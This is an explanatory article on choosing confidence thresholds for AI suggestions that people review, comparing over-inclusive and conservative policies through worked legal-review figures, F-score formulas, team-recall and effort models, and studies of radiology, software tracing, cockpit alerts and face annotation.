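# Many AI suggestions or few: how precision and recall trade off when a human reviews the output

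## The two policies and how they are measured

Many AI systems flag items for a person to check, such as possible tumours on a scan or possible bugs in a program, and the person decides which are real. Whoever sets up such a system has to choose how many doubtful candidates to show the reviewer. A longer list contains more mistakes but leaves fewer real items for the reviewer to find unaided.

Suppose a legal team has to find every document relevant to a lawsuit in a collection of 1,000. An AI first marks the documents that look relevant, and each mark is a suggestion. The reviewer opens each marked document and accepts the suggestion, rejects it, or corrects it (for example, if the document is relevant to a different issue in the case). The reviewer can also add a relevant document that the AI left unmarked, but has to find it among all the other unmarked ones.

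Data annotation often runs the same way. *SAM 3* (2025), a paper on a model that outlines objects in images, describes one such process. People first accepted or rejected outlines drawn by a model, then checked whether any object of the requested kind still had no outline. Images that failed the second check went to a correction stage, where people added, removed or edited outlines. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) divides the work of annotators who box faces in video into accepting, rejecting and "solving", which means drawing a missing box or repairing a badly placed one.

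### The confidence threshold

Most of these systems score each candidate and show only those that reach a confidence threshold. An over-inclusive policy sets a low threshold, so the system shows many suggestions, including doubtful ones, and leaves few true items unmarked. A conservative policy sets a high threshold and shows only the candidates with high scores. Xu and colleagues call the two kinds of AI "zealous" and "restrained". Both of their systems used the same face detector, but the zealous one kept every detection that scored at least 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the restrained one kept only those that scored at least 0.8.

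Moving the threshold usually exchanges false suggestions (wrong items that the AI proposed) for unsuggested items (true items that it did not propose), or the reverse. Lowering the threshold keeps everything already on the list and adds new candidates, so the number of true items on the list cannot fall. The added candidates have lower scores and tend to be wrong more often. But if the old threshold was much too high, they may all be correct, as the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, explains. The list then becomes both longer and more reliable.

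*Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings* (Huang, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for links between the general requirements for a piece of software and the detailed requirements that refine them. A language model classifies each candidate pair and outputs a confidence score. The test data contained 171 true links. Without a confidence threshold, the system suggested 359 links, of which 67 were correct. With the threshold at 1.00, the maximum, it suggested 145, of which 49 were correct. A reviewer using that threshold would have 196 fewer false suggestions to reject but 18 more true links to find.

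The same case shows two limits of thresholds. First, the model's stated confidence was nearly always 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00, so the engineers could choose among only a few distinct lists. Second, 104 of the 171 true links were missing even from the longest list. A threshold only filters candidates the system has generated, so lowering it cannot recover links that an earlier step failed to retrieve or that the model had already rejected.

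### Moving along the curve, or getting a better system

Precision is the share of suggestions that are correct, and recall is the share of all true items that are found. Plotting one against the other for the AI alone, at every possible threshold, gives the system's precision-recall curve. An over-inclusive policy and a conservative one are two points on the same curve. Switching to a better system, which has a different curve, can improve both precision and recall.

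In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) steered OpenAI's automated code reviewer with written instructions, which ranged from reporting only the most critical and certain faults to sharing as many findings as possible. Changing the instructions traded precision against recall. A newer model, GPT-5.1-Codex, with access to the whole code repository, did better than GPT-5 on both. When one product finds more bugs than another but also raises more false alarms, the two may be equally good, with the first set to a lower threshold for reporting bugs.

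Where on the curve one measures also matters. *SAM 3* counts only predictions with a confidence above 0.5, because average precision, a common summary score for detection models, does not measure whether the confidence values are reliable, and unreliable values make a model hard to use in practice, when someone has to pick a cut-off.

### Four outcomes and the running example

Comparing the AI's list with the truth sorts every item into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a correct suggestion, and a false positive (FP) is a false suggestion. A false negative (FN) is an unsuggested item. A true negative (TN) is an item that is not what the reviewer wants and that the AI rightly left off the list. The measures follow from the counts:

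Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Prevalence = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

Prevalence is the share of examined items that are true items. Suppose 100 of the legal team's 1,000 documents are relevant, so prevalence is 10%, and the team can run its AI at either of two thresholds.

| | Over-inclusive policy | Conservative policy |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 192 | 80 |
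| Correct suggestions (TP) | 96 | 72 |
| False suggestions (FP) | 96 | 8 |
| Unsuggested items (FN) | 4 | 28 |
| Rightly left off the list (TN) | 804 | 892 |
| Precision of the AI | 50% | 90% |
| Recall of the AI | 96% | 72% |
| F1 of the AI | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 documents that the AI sorts correctly, is not very useful here. The over-inclusive policy scores 90%, but so would an AI that suggested nothing, because 900 of the documents are irrelevant. People looking for rare items therefore use precision and recall, neither of which counts true negatives.

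Prevalence determines how long the list is. Berry (2026), in *Who’s Afraid of the Big Bad Imprecision?*, derives the relation from the fact that one can count the correct suggestions in two ways, as precision times the number of suggestions or as recall times the number of true items. Setting the two equal and dividing by the size of the collection gives

Share of items shown = prevalence × recall / precision

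The over-inclusive policy flags 0.10 × 0.96 / 0.50, or 19.2% of the collection, and the conservative policy flags 8%. A reviewer who checks only the flagged documents can skip about four-fifths of the collection even under the over-inclusive policy, where half the suggestions are wrong.

Precision depends on prevalence, so a precision figure from one collection does not carry over to another. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 documents were relevant and the AI picked up relevant and irrelevant documents at the same rates as before. The over-inclusive list would then hold about 10 correct suggestions and 106 false ones, a precision of 8%. The conservative list would hold about 7 correct and 9 false, a precision of 45%. Recall would not change for either list.

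### F1 and weighted F

To compare systems by a single number, researchers commonly use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two figures than an ordinary average does, so a system cannot make up for a terrible precision with a perfect recall. In the second form of the formula a false suggestion and an unsuggested item count exactly the same. Where they matter unequally, a weighted version is available:

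Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A β above 1 gives more weight to recall, and a β below 1 gives more to precision. The choice of β can change which policy scores higher. In the example, the two policies score the same at β = 1.6, but at β = 2 the over-inclusive policy scores 0.81 and the conservative one 0.75. Huang and colleagues found a smaller effect when they chose thresholds on a separate set of requirements, where F1 was highest at a threshold of 1.00 and F2 at 0.95.

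The formula does not set the value of β. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) bases the relative weight of precision and recall on "external considerations", meaning the task. Berry proposes 1/λ as a reasonable first estimate of β, where λ is the share of relevant items in the collection, because someone searching by hand has to examine 1/λ items on average to find a relevant one. In the example, β is then 10, and the over-inclusive policy scores higher, 0.95 to 0.72.

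### Why F1 cannot pick the better team

The F score, weighted or not, describes the AI's list before review. The reviewer then removes some false suggestions and adds some items the AI missed. How many the reviewer removes and adds depends on the person and the task.

A reviewer who catches every false suggestion but never looks beyond the list ends up with 96 of the 100 relevant documents under the over-inclusive policy and 72 under the conservative one, with no wrong documents in either case. A reviewer who accepts every suggestion and then searches the rest of the collection perfectly finds all 100 relevant documents under either policy, but also keeps 96 wrong ones under the over-inclusive policy and 8 under the conservative one. Each policy's F1 is the same for both reviewers, but the over-inclusive policy is better for the first and the conservative policy is better for the second.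 Real reviewers fall somewhere between these two, and the team's recall and hours of checking depend on where they fall.

F1 also doesn't measure how much work reviewers must do. Berry compares a tool that has 100% recall and 50% precision with one that has 90% recall and 70% precision. The second has the higher F1, 79% compared with 67%. At a prevalence of 10%, people must check 20% of the collection with the first tool and 12.9% with the second. Choosing by F1 therefore means missing a tenth of the true items to avoid checking another 7.1% of the collection. Berry thinks this is a bad trade when the task is critical and the alternative is to search everything by hand. That seems right, but it depends on people rejecting false suggestions without also rejecting many correct ones, and Berry concedes that vetting, the checking of suggestions one by one, almost always loses a few correct ones.

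Experiments with real reviewers also show that F1 is a poor guide. In the face annotation study by Xu and colleagues, the restrained AI alone had an F1 of 93.4%, compared with 90.9% for the other AI. After the annotators' work, the two teams were nearly equal, at 96.9% and 96.8%, and the annotators with the lower-scoring AI finished sooner. The two AIs differed in the software they used to track faces between frames as well as in their thresholds.

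Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues (2026) varied only the AI's threshold in a chest X-ray study from Osaka, *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*. Six radiologists read 375 radiographs, 139 of which showed lung opacities, in two sessions a month apart, one with the threshold at 0.10 and the other at 0.35. The counts for opacities were as follows, with those involving radiologists averaged over all six.

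| | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone: true positives | 135 | 129 |
| AI alone: false positives | 144 | 107 |
| Radiologists without AI: true positives | 123.3 | 122.2 |
| Radiologists without AI: false positives | 106.7 | 96.5 |
| Radiologists with AI: true positives | 127.8 | 126.7 |
| Radiologists with AI: false positives | 112.7 | 100.7 |

On its own, the AI made six more true findings at the lower threshold than at the higher one, but the difference shrank to about one once radiologists made the decision. Tomiyama and colleagues report that the higher threshold led to fewer false alarms, but most of the gap in the last row was already there when the same radiologists read the images without the AI in the same sessions. Compared with those unaided readings, the AI added 4.5 true findings at either threshold, along with 6.0 false ones at the lower threshold and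 4.2 at the higher. The threshold therefore affected the final reading much less than it affected the AI's own output.

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general argument behind these results. It models a person who either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem alone, which takes effort. The AI's accuracy then matters only on the cases where the person accepts its answer, so a model that is worse overall but more reliable on those cases can be the better partner. In a simulation on artificial data, training a simple model to benefit the team cut its accuracy from 85.8% to 69.3% but raised the team's score, after deductions for effort and mistakes, from 0.593 to 0.654. On the four real datasets the same score went down, so the argument holds in principle, but optimising for the team is hard in practice.

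### Where the choice arises

Berry lists tasks in which people search a large body of material for rare items, such as signs of disease in medical images, defects in code, documents for legal proceedings and studies for systematic reviews in medicine. Data annotation also belongs on this list. Either the developer or the user may control the threshold. In radiology it is probably the developer, because, as Tomiyama and colleagues note, letting users adjust the threshold freely might cause difficulties with medical device regulation. Code review tools often let the user set it. Anthropic's *Code Review* plugin scores each finding from 0 to 100 and posts only those at 80 or above, unless the user edits that number. Anthropic's review command, described in the company's documentation page *Code Review*, instead offers a choice of effort levels. Lower levels report only the most confident findings,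 while higher levels give broader coverage and may include less certain findings.

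## How suggestions become a final result and hours of checking

A relevant document can enter the legal team's final set in two ways. Either the AI suggests it and the reviewer accepts the suggestion, or the AI leaves it unmarked and the reviewer finds it anyway. Adding the two gives the team's recall:

Team recall = aR + d(1 − R)

R is the AI's recall. The acceptance rate, a, is the probability that the reviewer accepts a correct suggestion. The addition rate, d, is the probability that the reviewer finds and adds an item the AI did not suggest. False suggestions take up the reviewer's time and attention, so they may lower both rates even though they do not appear in the formula.

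### How overload can reverse the ranking

Suppose the reviewer accepts 95% of correct suggestions and finds half of the relevant documents the AI didn't suggest. Under the over-inclusive policy, team recall is 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 93.2%. Under the conservative policy, it is 0.95 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.28, or 82.4%.

Now suppose the longer list overloads the reviewer, who begins to skim. Under the over-inclusive policy, a falls to 0.80 and d to 0.20, while the reviewer with the short list works as before. Team recall with the longer list is then 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.04, or 77.6%, so the conservative policy has the higher recall.

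The fall in a causes nearly all of the over-inclusive policy's loss of recall. If a had stayed at 0.95 and d had dropped to zero, team recall would still have been 91.2%, because only four relevant documents depend on the reviewer's own search. With d at 0.5, the policy would lose its lead once a fell below about 0.84. The conservative policy leaves 28 documents to the search, so it loses more recall when the reviewer stops looking. A drop in d from 0.5 to 0.20 would cut its team recall from 82.4% to 74.0%.

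The final set may also contain wrong documents. If the reviewer accepts one false suggestion in ten, about ten wrong documents get through under the over-inclusive policy and about one under the conservative policy. The team's precision is then 91% and 99%, respectively, if we leave out the overload and any wrong documents the reviewer adds.

### What the AI misses, people often miss too

Rearranging the formula gives team recall = d + (a − d)R, so each extra point of AI recall adds a − d points to team recall. In the example without overload, a − d is 0.45, so a 24-point gain in AI recall adds 10.8 points to team recall. If a and d were equal, raising the AI's recall would not change the team's. Even with perfect AI recall, team recall is only a, so a better AI cannot make up for a reviewer who rejects correct suggestions.

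Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, derived the same relation, written for misses instead of finds. They were studying software that marks suspicious features on mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. To show how it works, they made up an example with two kinds of cancer, using numbers of a realistic size. Restated in terms of a and d, it looks like this:

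| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers in practice | 90% | 10% |
| Missed by the software | 7% | 41% |
| Acceptance rate (a) | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Addition rate (d) | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Missed by the team | 14.3% | 60.5% |

Overall, the team misses 18.9% of cancers. If the software missed a tenth as many easy cancers, the team would still miss 18.7%, because readers find most of those without a mark from the software. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower the team's miss rate to 17.1%, even though only a tenth of cancers are difficult.

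The example also shows why a reader's general skill is a poor guide to d. The addition rate is 75% averaged over all the cancers but 54% among those the software misses, because about two-fifths of the missed cancers are difficult.

Readers might avoid the problem by examining the image before looking at the marks. A cancer would then go unnoticed only if both the reader and the software overlooked it. If the software overlooked 10% of cancers and the reader 20%, independently, both would overlook only 2%. Strigini and colleagues do not expect independence. If the reader and the software tend to overlook the same cancers, one has to add a covariance term to that 2%, which makes the share larger. The reader can notice a cancer and still judge it harmless. Strigini and colleagues also doubt that readers keep noticing and judging separate, or that a mark leaves the judgement unaffected.

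Lowering a confidence threshold probably has the same problem. The 24 relevant documents that only the over-inclusive policy suggests score lower than the other 72, and may well be harder for a person to recognise. The policy's gain depends on how often the reviewer would accept those 24 when marked and find them when unmarked. If those rates are 70% and 50%, team recall rises by 4.8 points instead of 10.8.

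So a and d vary with both the items and the person reviewing them. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed data from 50 professionals reading 180 mammograms and found that the software helped weaker readers and hindered stronger ones. Strigini and colleagues point out that users may also become complacent or learn to spot the software's failures, and that rates from a trial with many cancers may not hold in screening, where fewer than 1% of patients have cancer. They therefore trust the formula for small changes to the software but are wary of using it for large ones, and a move from 80 suggestions to 192 is large.

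### Hours of checking

A simple estimate of the reviewer's time is

Time = suggestions × time per check + additions × time per addition

When d is 0.5, the reviewer adds two documents under the over-inclusive policy and 14 under the conservative policy. We assume each addition takes three minutes, including the time spent searching for the document.

| | Over-inclusive policy | Conservative policy |
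|---|---|---|
| Suggestions to check | 192 | 80 |
| Documents added | 2 | 14 |
| Total time at 20 seconds per check | 70 minutes | 69 minutes |
| Total time at 10 seconds per check | 38 minutes | 55 minutes |

The policies take the same total time at about 19 seconds per check. At that speed, the over-inclusive policy is better as long as a does not drop, because it yields about 11 more relevant documents.

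Speed and acceptance may be related, though. The overloaded reviewer who skims at 10 seconds per check and adds almost nothing finishes in about 34 minutes, with a team recall of 77.6%. This would look like an improvement if we compared only the hours.

Dekhtyar, Hayes and Smith (2011), in *Towards a Model of Analyst Effort for Traceability Research*, built a similar model for engineers who trace links between software documents. They measure effort in units of one check and let α stand for the number of checks that take as long as finding one missing link by hand. The engineer checks the whole list and then searches until every true link has turned up:

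Effort = suggestions + α × unsuggested items × share of the collection not yet checked

For the legal team, this gives 192 + 3.2α under the over-inclusive policy and 80 + 25.8α under the conservative policy, so the over-inclusive policy saves time if α is above about 5. At 20 seconds per check and three minutes per addition, α is 9, and review takes 74 minutes under the over-inclusive policy and 104 under the conservative one. The gap is much wider than in the table because this reviewer has to find all 28 documents that the conservative policy leaves out, instead of stopping after half.

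A tool can have higher precision and higher recall than another and still take longer to use. Dekhtyar and colleagues imagine 500 true links among 20,000 possible ones. The first tool suggests 5,000 links with 4% precision and 40% recall. The second suggests 6,000 with 5% precision and 60% recall. The effort is 5,000 + 225α for the first and 6,000 + 140α for the second, so the first takes less work whenever α is below about 12.

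Checking a list saves effort roughly when its precision exceeds 1/α. At a precision of 20%, for example, the reviewer checks five suggestions for each true link, which is worthwhile if finding one by hand takes longer than five checks. But precision often varies along the list. In another of their examples, a tool suggests 225 links, of which 45 are true, and 25 of the true ones are among the first 50. If α is 5, an engineer who checks those 50 and then searches by hand needs 174 units of effort, compared with 249 for checking all 225 first. If α is 10, checking all 225 first takes less effort, 273 units compared with 298.

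*Evaluation of Tools for Hairy Requirements Engineering and Software Engineering Tasks* (Berry, 2017) puts α between 10 and 45 for tracing. One research group had estimated that finding a link by hand takes 15 minutes on average, and another had timed it at 10 to 45 minutes. Neither reported how long it takes to check a suggested link, so Berry assumed one minute. That assumption is meant to be cautious, but the checking time is still a guess.

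The time per addition is the weakest part of these calculations. Only one in 202 of the documents left unmarked by the over-inclusive AI is relevant, compared with one in 33 under the conservative policy. A reviewer reading unmarked documents at random would therefore need far longer to find each relevant one under the over-inclusive policy. Three minutes is plausible only if the reviewer has something to search for, such as a name or a keyword. Dekhtyar and colleagues assume that each addition takes less time as the unchecked part of the collection shrinks, but they don't account for the remaining true items also becoming scarcer.

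The reviewer also doesn't know when they have found the last relevant document. To be certain, the team would have to read everything. That would take about five and a half hours at 20 seconds per document under either policy, so the AI would save no time. The team can therefore save a lot of time only if it trusts the AI enough to leave most unmarked documents unread.

### Why rare targets make low precision tolerable

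Berry's argument for over-inclusive tools starts from this saving. The formula for the share of items shown also works in reverse. As Berry suggests, a developer can first ask the reviewers how much of the collection they are willing to check, and then work out the lowest precision they can tolerate:

Lowest tolerable precision = prevalence × recall / largest share people will check

For a tool with perfect recall, the results are as follows.

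| Largest share people will check | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 5% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 10% |

An AI needs less precision to save the reviewer work when relevant documents are rarer, because the length of its list then depends mostly on the number of false suggestions. The over-inclusive AI in the running example marks about 11% of irrelevant documents. When prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, its precision drops from 50% to 8%, but its list also shrinks, from 19% of the collection to about 12%. The reviewer checks 12 suggestions for each relevant document, up from two, but without the AI would have to read about 100 documents for each relevant one, up from ten.

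The comparison is always with searching everything by hand, and a small share of a huge collection can still be a lot of work. Berry tests the formula on two sets of software documents from an earlier evaluation. In the first, 41 of 931 possible links were true, and a tool with perfect recall and 10.1% precision left 43.1% of the pairs to check. In the second, 361 of 51,700 were true, and the same method, with 97.1% recall and 1.5% precision, left 42.8% to check. The shares are nearly identical, but at one minute per pair, the first list takes less than seven hours to check and the second about 370.

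Berry thinks a tool with 2% precision is probably not worth evaluating again, even if its recall is perfect. At 0.7%, the lowest prevalence he had found for tracing, such a tool would still leave 35% of the input to check, which he calls uncomfortably big.

#### Faster vetting and the weight in the F score

Checking an item on a list is usually quicker than judging the same item during a manual search, because the tool can show everything the reviewer needs in one place. Berry calls the ratio of manual time to checking time the vetting speed-up, written as a (unrelated to the acceptance rate). If the list contains 20% of the collection and the speed-up is 2, checking the list takes a tenth as long as a full manual search.

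He also includes the speed-up in the weighted F score. His first estimate of β is 1/prevalence, and he multiplies it by the speed-up to express the work of a manual search as a number of suggestion checks. At 10% prevalence and a speed-up of 2, β rises from 10 to 20.

There is a complication, because the usual formula squares β. Written in counts, it is

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

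Because the formula squares β, a β of 10 makes one correct item the AI didn't suggest count as much as 100 false suggestions. Berry suggests using β without the square, which is right if β is meant to be a ratio of working times. In the running example, with an unsquared β of 10, the over-inclusive policy scores 0.89 and the conservative policy 0.73, so the ranking stays the same but the gap is smaller.

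A weight derived from working time makes sense if someone will search for the items the AI missed. If nobody will, a missed item adds no working time, and the weight should reflect the harm of missing it, which prevalence does not measure.

### Does vetting keep the true items?

Berry limits the argument to tasks that people have plenty of time for and must do in full, by hand if necessary. He excludes optional tasks, tasks where lower recall is enough, and tools such as search engines, whose users leave if they see too many wrong results.

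The condition about time matters a good deal. If the legal team's reviewer has only 40 minutes and each check takes 20 seconds, the reviewer can check 120 of the 192 suggestions under the over-inclusive policy. If the suggestions come in random order, the reviewer ends up with about 57 relevant documents. Under the conservative policy, the reviewer can check all 80 suggestions and spend the remaining 13 minutes searching, for a total of about 73. Showing the most confident suggestions first would raise the over-inclusive total to about 77.

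Berry also assumes that vetting removes very few true items. If a tool has perfect recall, the team's recall depends entirely on this assumption, because it equals a, the share of correct suggestions that users accept. In his scenario, experts working by hand find 85% of the true items, so a tool with perfect recall improves on that only if its users accept more than 85% of the correct suggestions.

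In *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing* (2011), Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues asked 84 students to each correct a list of suggested links between 32 requirements and 17 tests for a small program. There were 23 true links. The lists differed in quality, and the researchers grouped them by whether precision and recall were above or below 50%.

| Starting list | Students | Average change in recall | Final recall | Final precision |
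|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision, low recall | 10 | +33.8 points | 64.6% | 64.5% |
| Low precision, high recall | 26 | −11.1 points | 60.9% | 52.9% |
| High precision, low recall | 14 | +23.8 points | 52.7% | 61.0% |
| High precision, high recall | 34 | −7.4 points | 64.3% | 73.0% |

Students who started with the kind of list Berry recommends lost 11 points of recall, more than a slight loss. Those who started with short, precise lists gained 24 points but lowered the precision. Final recall did not differ statistically significantly between the four groups. In the formula, a was not far above d, so the starting list's recall had little influence on the final recall.

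More vetting effort did not prevent the losses. Fourteen students reported checking almost every suggested link, and their recall fell by 24 points on average, to 44.7%. Most had started with high-recall lists and so had more recall to lose, but they also rejected many true links.

The participants were students with about an hour to work, and their extra credit did not depend on the quality of their results. They could also search all 544 possible pairs by hand, so d was much higher than it would be in a large collection. In the tasks Berry has in mind, d may be close to zero, and then a high-recall list is worth having even if reviewers discard a fair part of it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against over-inclusive tools for such tasks, but good evidence that a can be far below 1.

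### A person judging after an automated detector

Even a perfectly attentive reviewer should treat suggestions differently under the two policies. Signal detection theory explains why. It describes how observers decide whether something is present when the evidence is noisy. An observer answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a criterion, which sets the balance between misses and false alarms. Sensitivity measures how well the evidence separates true items from the rest. The AI's confidence threshold is a criterion in this sense, and the reviewer has one too.

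*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) applied the theory to people who monitor factories, cockpits and power plants with the help of automatic alarms. It modelled the person and the alarm as two noisy channels whose errors partly coincide.

In the running example, the odds that a marked document is relevant are 1 to 1 with the over-inclusive AI and 9 to 1 with the conservative AI. A sensible reviewer will therefore demand more evidence before accepting a suggestion from the over-inclusive AI. The odds that an unmarked document is relevant are 1 to 201 under the over-inclusive policy and about 1 to 32 under the conservative policy, so the reviewer should also demand more evidence under the over-inclusive policy before judging an unmarked document relevant.

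To see how much this could matter, suppose a reviewer looks at every document, marked or not, and makes errors independently of the AI. The strength of the evidence is normally distributed, with an average two standard deviations higher for relevant documents than for irrelevant ones. The reviewer knows the odds and tries to make as few errors as possible.

| | Over-inclusive policy | Conservative policy |
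|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate (a) | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Addition rate (d) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Relevant documents missed | 19 | 23 |
| Wrong documents kept | 15 | 7 |
| Total errors | 34 | 30 |

Both rates are lower under the over-inclusive policy, even though this reviewer never gets tired. If a miss is ten times as bad as a wrong document, the reviewer should accept documents on weaker evidence. The over-inclusive policy then does better, with four misses instead of nine and slightly under 60 wrong documents under either policy.

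Sorkin and Woods found that the performance of the whole system depends heavily on how the alarm's threshold fits the person's strategy. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm the best detection and false alarm rates on its own, but in Sorkin and Woods's analysis this does not give the best result for the person and alarm together. They recommend taking the person's workload into account, since someone with little spare time cannot investigate every alarm.

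The benefit also depends on how much the reviewer and the AI rely on the same information. In an experiment by Elvers and Elrif (1997), *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, people watched for abnormal states with the help of an alarm while doing a second task. The more the person and the alarm relied on the same information, the less sensitive the combination was. The alarm was sometimes not worth having, especially when the overlap was large. Elvers and Elrif think a large overlap is probably usual outside the laboratory. A reviewer and an AI that read the same document or look at the same scan share much of their information.

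*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports experiments in which student pilots kept a cursor on target while watching a display for aircraft that would come too close, with an automatic alert to help them. In the first experiment the alert missed 10 of 46 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms. In the second it missed 4 and gave 16. With the second alert the pilots responded less readily, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the cursor task. This result favours a lower threshold for alerts. The paper also summarises Sorkin and Woods, whose work favours a higher one because it shows that a person with an alert may beat the person alone only when false alarms are fairly rare. More than half of the aircraft in the pilot experiments were real conflicts, however, so even the second alert was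 right nearly three times out of four. With rare targets, the same alert would be wrong most of the time.

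## Rejecting versus adding: the face annotation experiment

When someone blurs the faces in a video to protect people's privacy, missing a face can do more harm than blurring a patch of wall, because the face may identify a bystander who never agreed to appear. Xu and colleagues used this task to compare their zealous and restrained AIs, in probably the most direct test of the two policies so far. Professional annotators had to put a box around every face in 30-second clips (900 frames each) from *Ego4D* (2021), a large collection of everyday video that people recorded with wearable cameras.

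### What it costs to fix each kind of error

A face that stays in view for ten seconds needs a box in 300 frames. Annotation software joins these boxes into a track, which follows one face from frame to frame. If the AI has tracked something that isn't a face, the annotator deletes the track with two clicks, however long it is.

Adding a missing track takes much more work than rejecting a wrong one. The annotator has to notice the face and then draw boxes along its path. The annotator draws a box in one frame and another some frames later, and the software interpolates the boxes between them along a straight line. A few hand-drawn boxes are enough for a face that moves steadily, but the annotator has to draw more if the person turns away, passes behind someone else or comes closer. The work therefore grows with the number of frames, though more slowly for faces that move steadily.

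As a made-up example, suppose that rejecting a wrong track takes five seconds and drawing a missing one takes five minutes. Drawing a track then takes 60 times as long as rejecting one, so the AI could suggest up to about 60 wrong tracks for each one it saved the annotator from drawing, and the annotator would still save time. For the legal team in the running example, the ratio was only 9, because the reviewer has to read part of a document before rejecting it.

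Xu and colleagues used the annotation tools themselves and watched annotators' screens for many hours. They concluded that improving precision takes people much less effort than improving recall, and that the AI should therefore find more of the faces, leaving people to draw only the hardest ones.

### Two AIs with one face detector

The shared detector looks for faces in each frame separately. A second program, the tracker, then joins the boxes from successive frames into tracks. The restrained AI, with its threshold of 0.8, used an existing tracker, ByteTrack. For the zealous AI, with its threshold of 0.01, Xu and colleagues wrote a new tracker designed for people reviewing the output.

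Almost anything round and pale can score 0.01, so showing the annotators every detection would have given them far too many boxes to review. A tracker can remove many of these by comparing frames. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) explains that a weak detection is probably real if it continues the path of an object already being tracked, and probably background if it fits no path.

After tracking, few of the zealous AI's boxes were wrong. Its F1 was 90.9%, which requires a precision of at least 83% even with perfect recall, so at least five out of six boxes that the annotators saw were correct. The over-inclusive policy in the running example has a precision of 50%, and many real systems with low thresholds do worse. The experiment therefore compares a conservative AI with one that is only moderately over-inclusive, and we cannot infer from it how annotators would cope with a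 list that is mostly wrong.

### The experiment

The 78 annotators worked in three groups. One group had no AI, one reviewed the restrained AI's boxes and one reviewed the zealous AI's. In the first part, each person annotated 24 videos in random order, which took two to three weeks. The two groups with AI knew that they were correcting an AI's output but not that there were two versions. In the second part, everyone annotated another 12 videos of similar scenes without AI. The study took 3,466 hours of annotation.

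The annotators earned a fixed hourly rate, so they had no particular reason to hurry. The times below for the groups with AI include the time spent computing the suggestions.

| | No AI | Restrained AI | Zealous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hours per video | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| F1 of the AI alone | – | 93.4% | 90.9% |
| F1 of the finished annotation | 94.5% | 96.9% | 96.8% |

The group with the zealous AI needed 20% less time than the group with the restrained AI and 30% less than the group without AI. Its recall was also significantly higher than the restrained group's. The two groups had practically the same F1, so the zealous group's precision must have been a little lower, which means its annotators left more wrong boxes in place. When the boxes are used for blurring, the higher recall is worth the extra wrong boxes.

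Xu and colleagues also emphasise that annotators raised the zealous AI's F1 by 5.9 points and the restrained AI's by only 3.5. The larger gain is weaker evidence for the zealous AI than it looks, because that AI started lower and had more errors that were easy to remove, and both groups finished with about the same F1. Fewer annotation hours and higher recall are better reasons to prefer the zealous AI.

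#### Crowded scenes and new annotators

Easy videos took about the same time in all three groups. Interpolation already works well when there is only one face to follow, and the researchers suggest skipping the AI for videos with at most one person in each frame. Annotators finished the medium and hard videos faster with the zealous AI than with the restrained AI or by hand.

Recall showed a similar pattern. In the hard videos, which had three or more faces to follow at once, fewer of the zealous group's annotations fell far below the average. This matters more for privacy than a small change in the average does, since one badly annotated video can expose several people. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that following many faces pushes attention to its limit, so it helps if the annotator can reject boxes instead of searching for faces.

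The AIs' effects also depended on the annotators' experience. The zealous AI made both new and veteran annotators faster than their counterparts without AI, while the restrained AI made only the veterans faster. Both AIs raised the veterans' recall. Only the zealous AI raised the new annotators' recall, and that increase barely reached statistical significance.

Veterans were slower than newcomers overall, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that veterans know what pace the employer will accept and, because they are paid by the hour, see no reason to work faster. If so, the recorded hours partly reflect how fast people chose to work, and an AI may be able to save more time than it did in this experiment.

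### After the AI was taken away

In the second part of the study, the restrained group was slower than both other groups, mainly because its new annotators were slow on hard videos. Its recall was also lower than the zealous group's, mainly because of its veterans. The zealous group worked as fast as the people who had never had an AI. These results are surprising because the restrained group had spent weeks drawing the faces that its AI missed, while the zealous group had mostly practised deleting boxes.

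Xu and colleagues offer two explanations. The restrained AI's tracker was not designed for human review, and new annotators may have picked up bad habits while repairing its output. Annotators may also have come to see the AI's incomplete boxes as good enough and then worked to that standard on their own, whereas those who used the zealous AI had seen how many faces a finished annotation should contain.

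The restrained group may simply have happened to include some slow newcomers, who would have been slow in the second part without any damage to their skills. This would also fit the first part, where the restrained AI failed to speed up the newcomers. The researchers could not check whether the groups were equally fast to begin with, because the procedure had no round of manual work before the AI was introduced. Training may still be the right explanation, but the researchers cannot tell its effect apart from a difference between the people.

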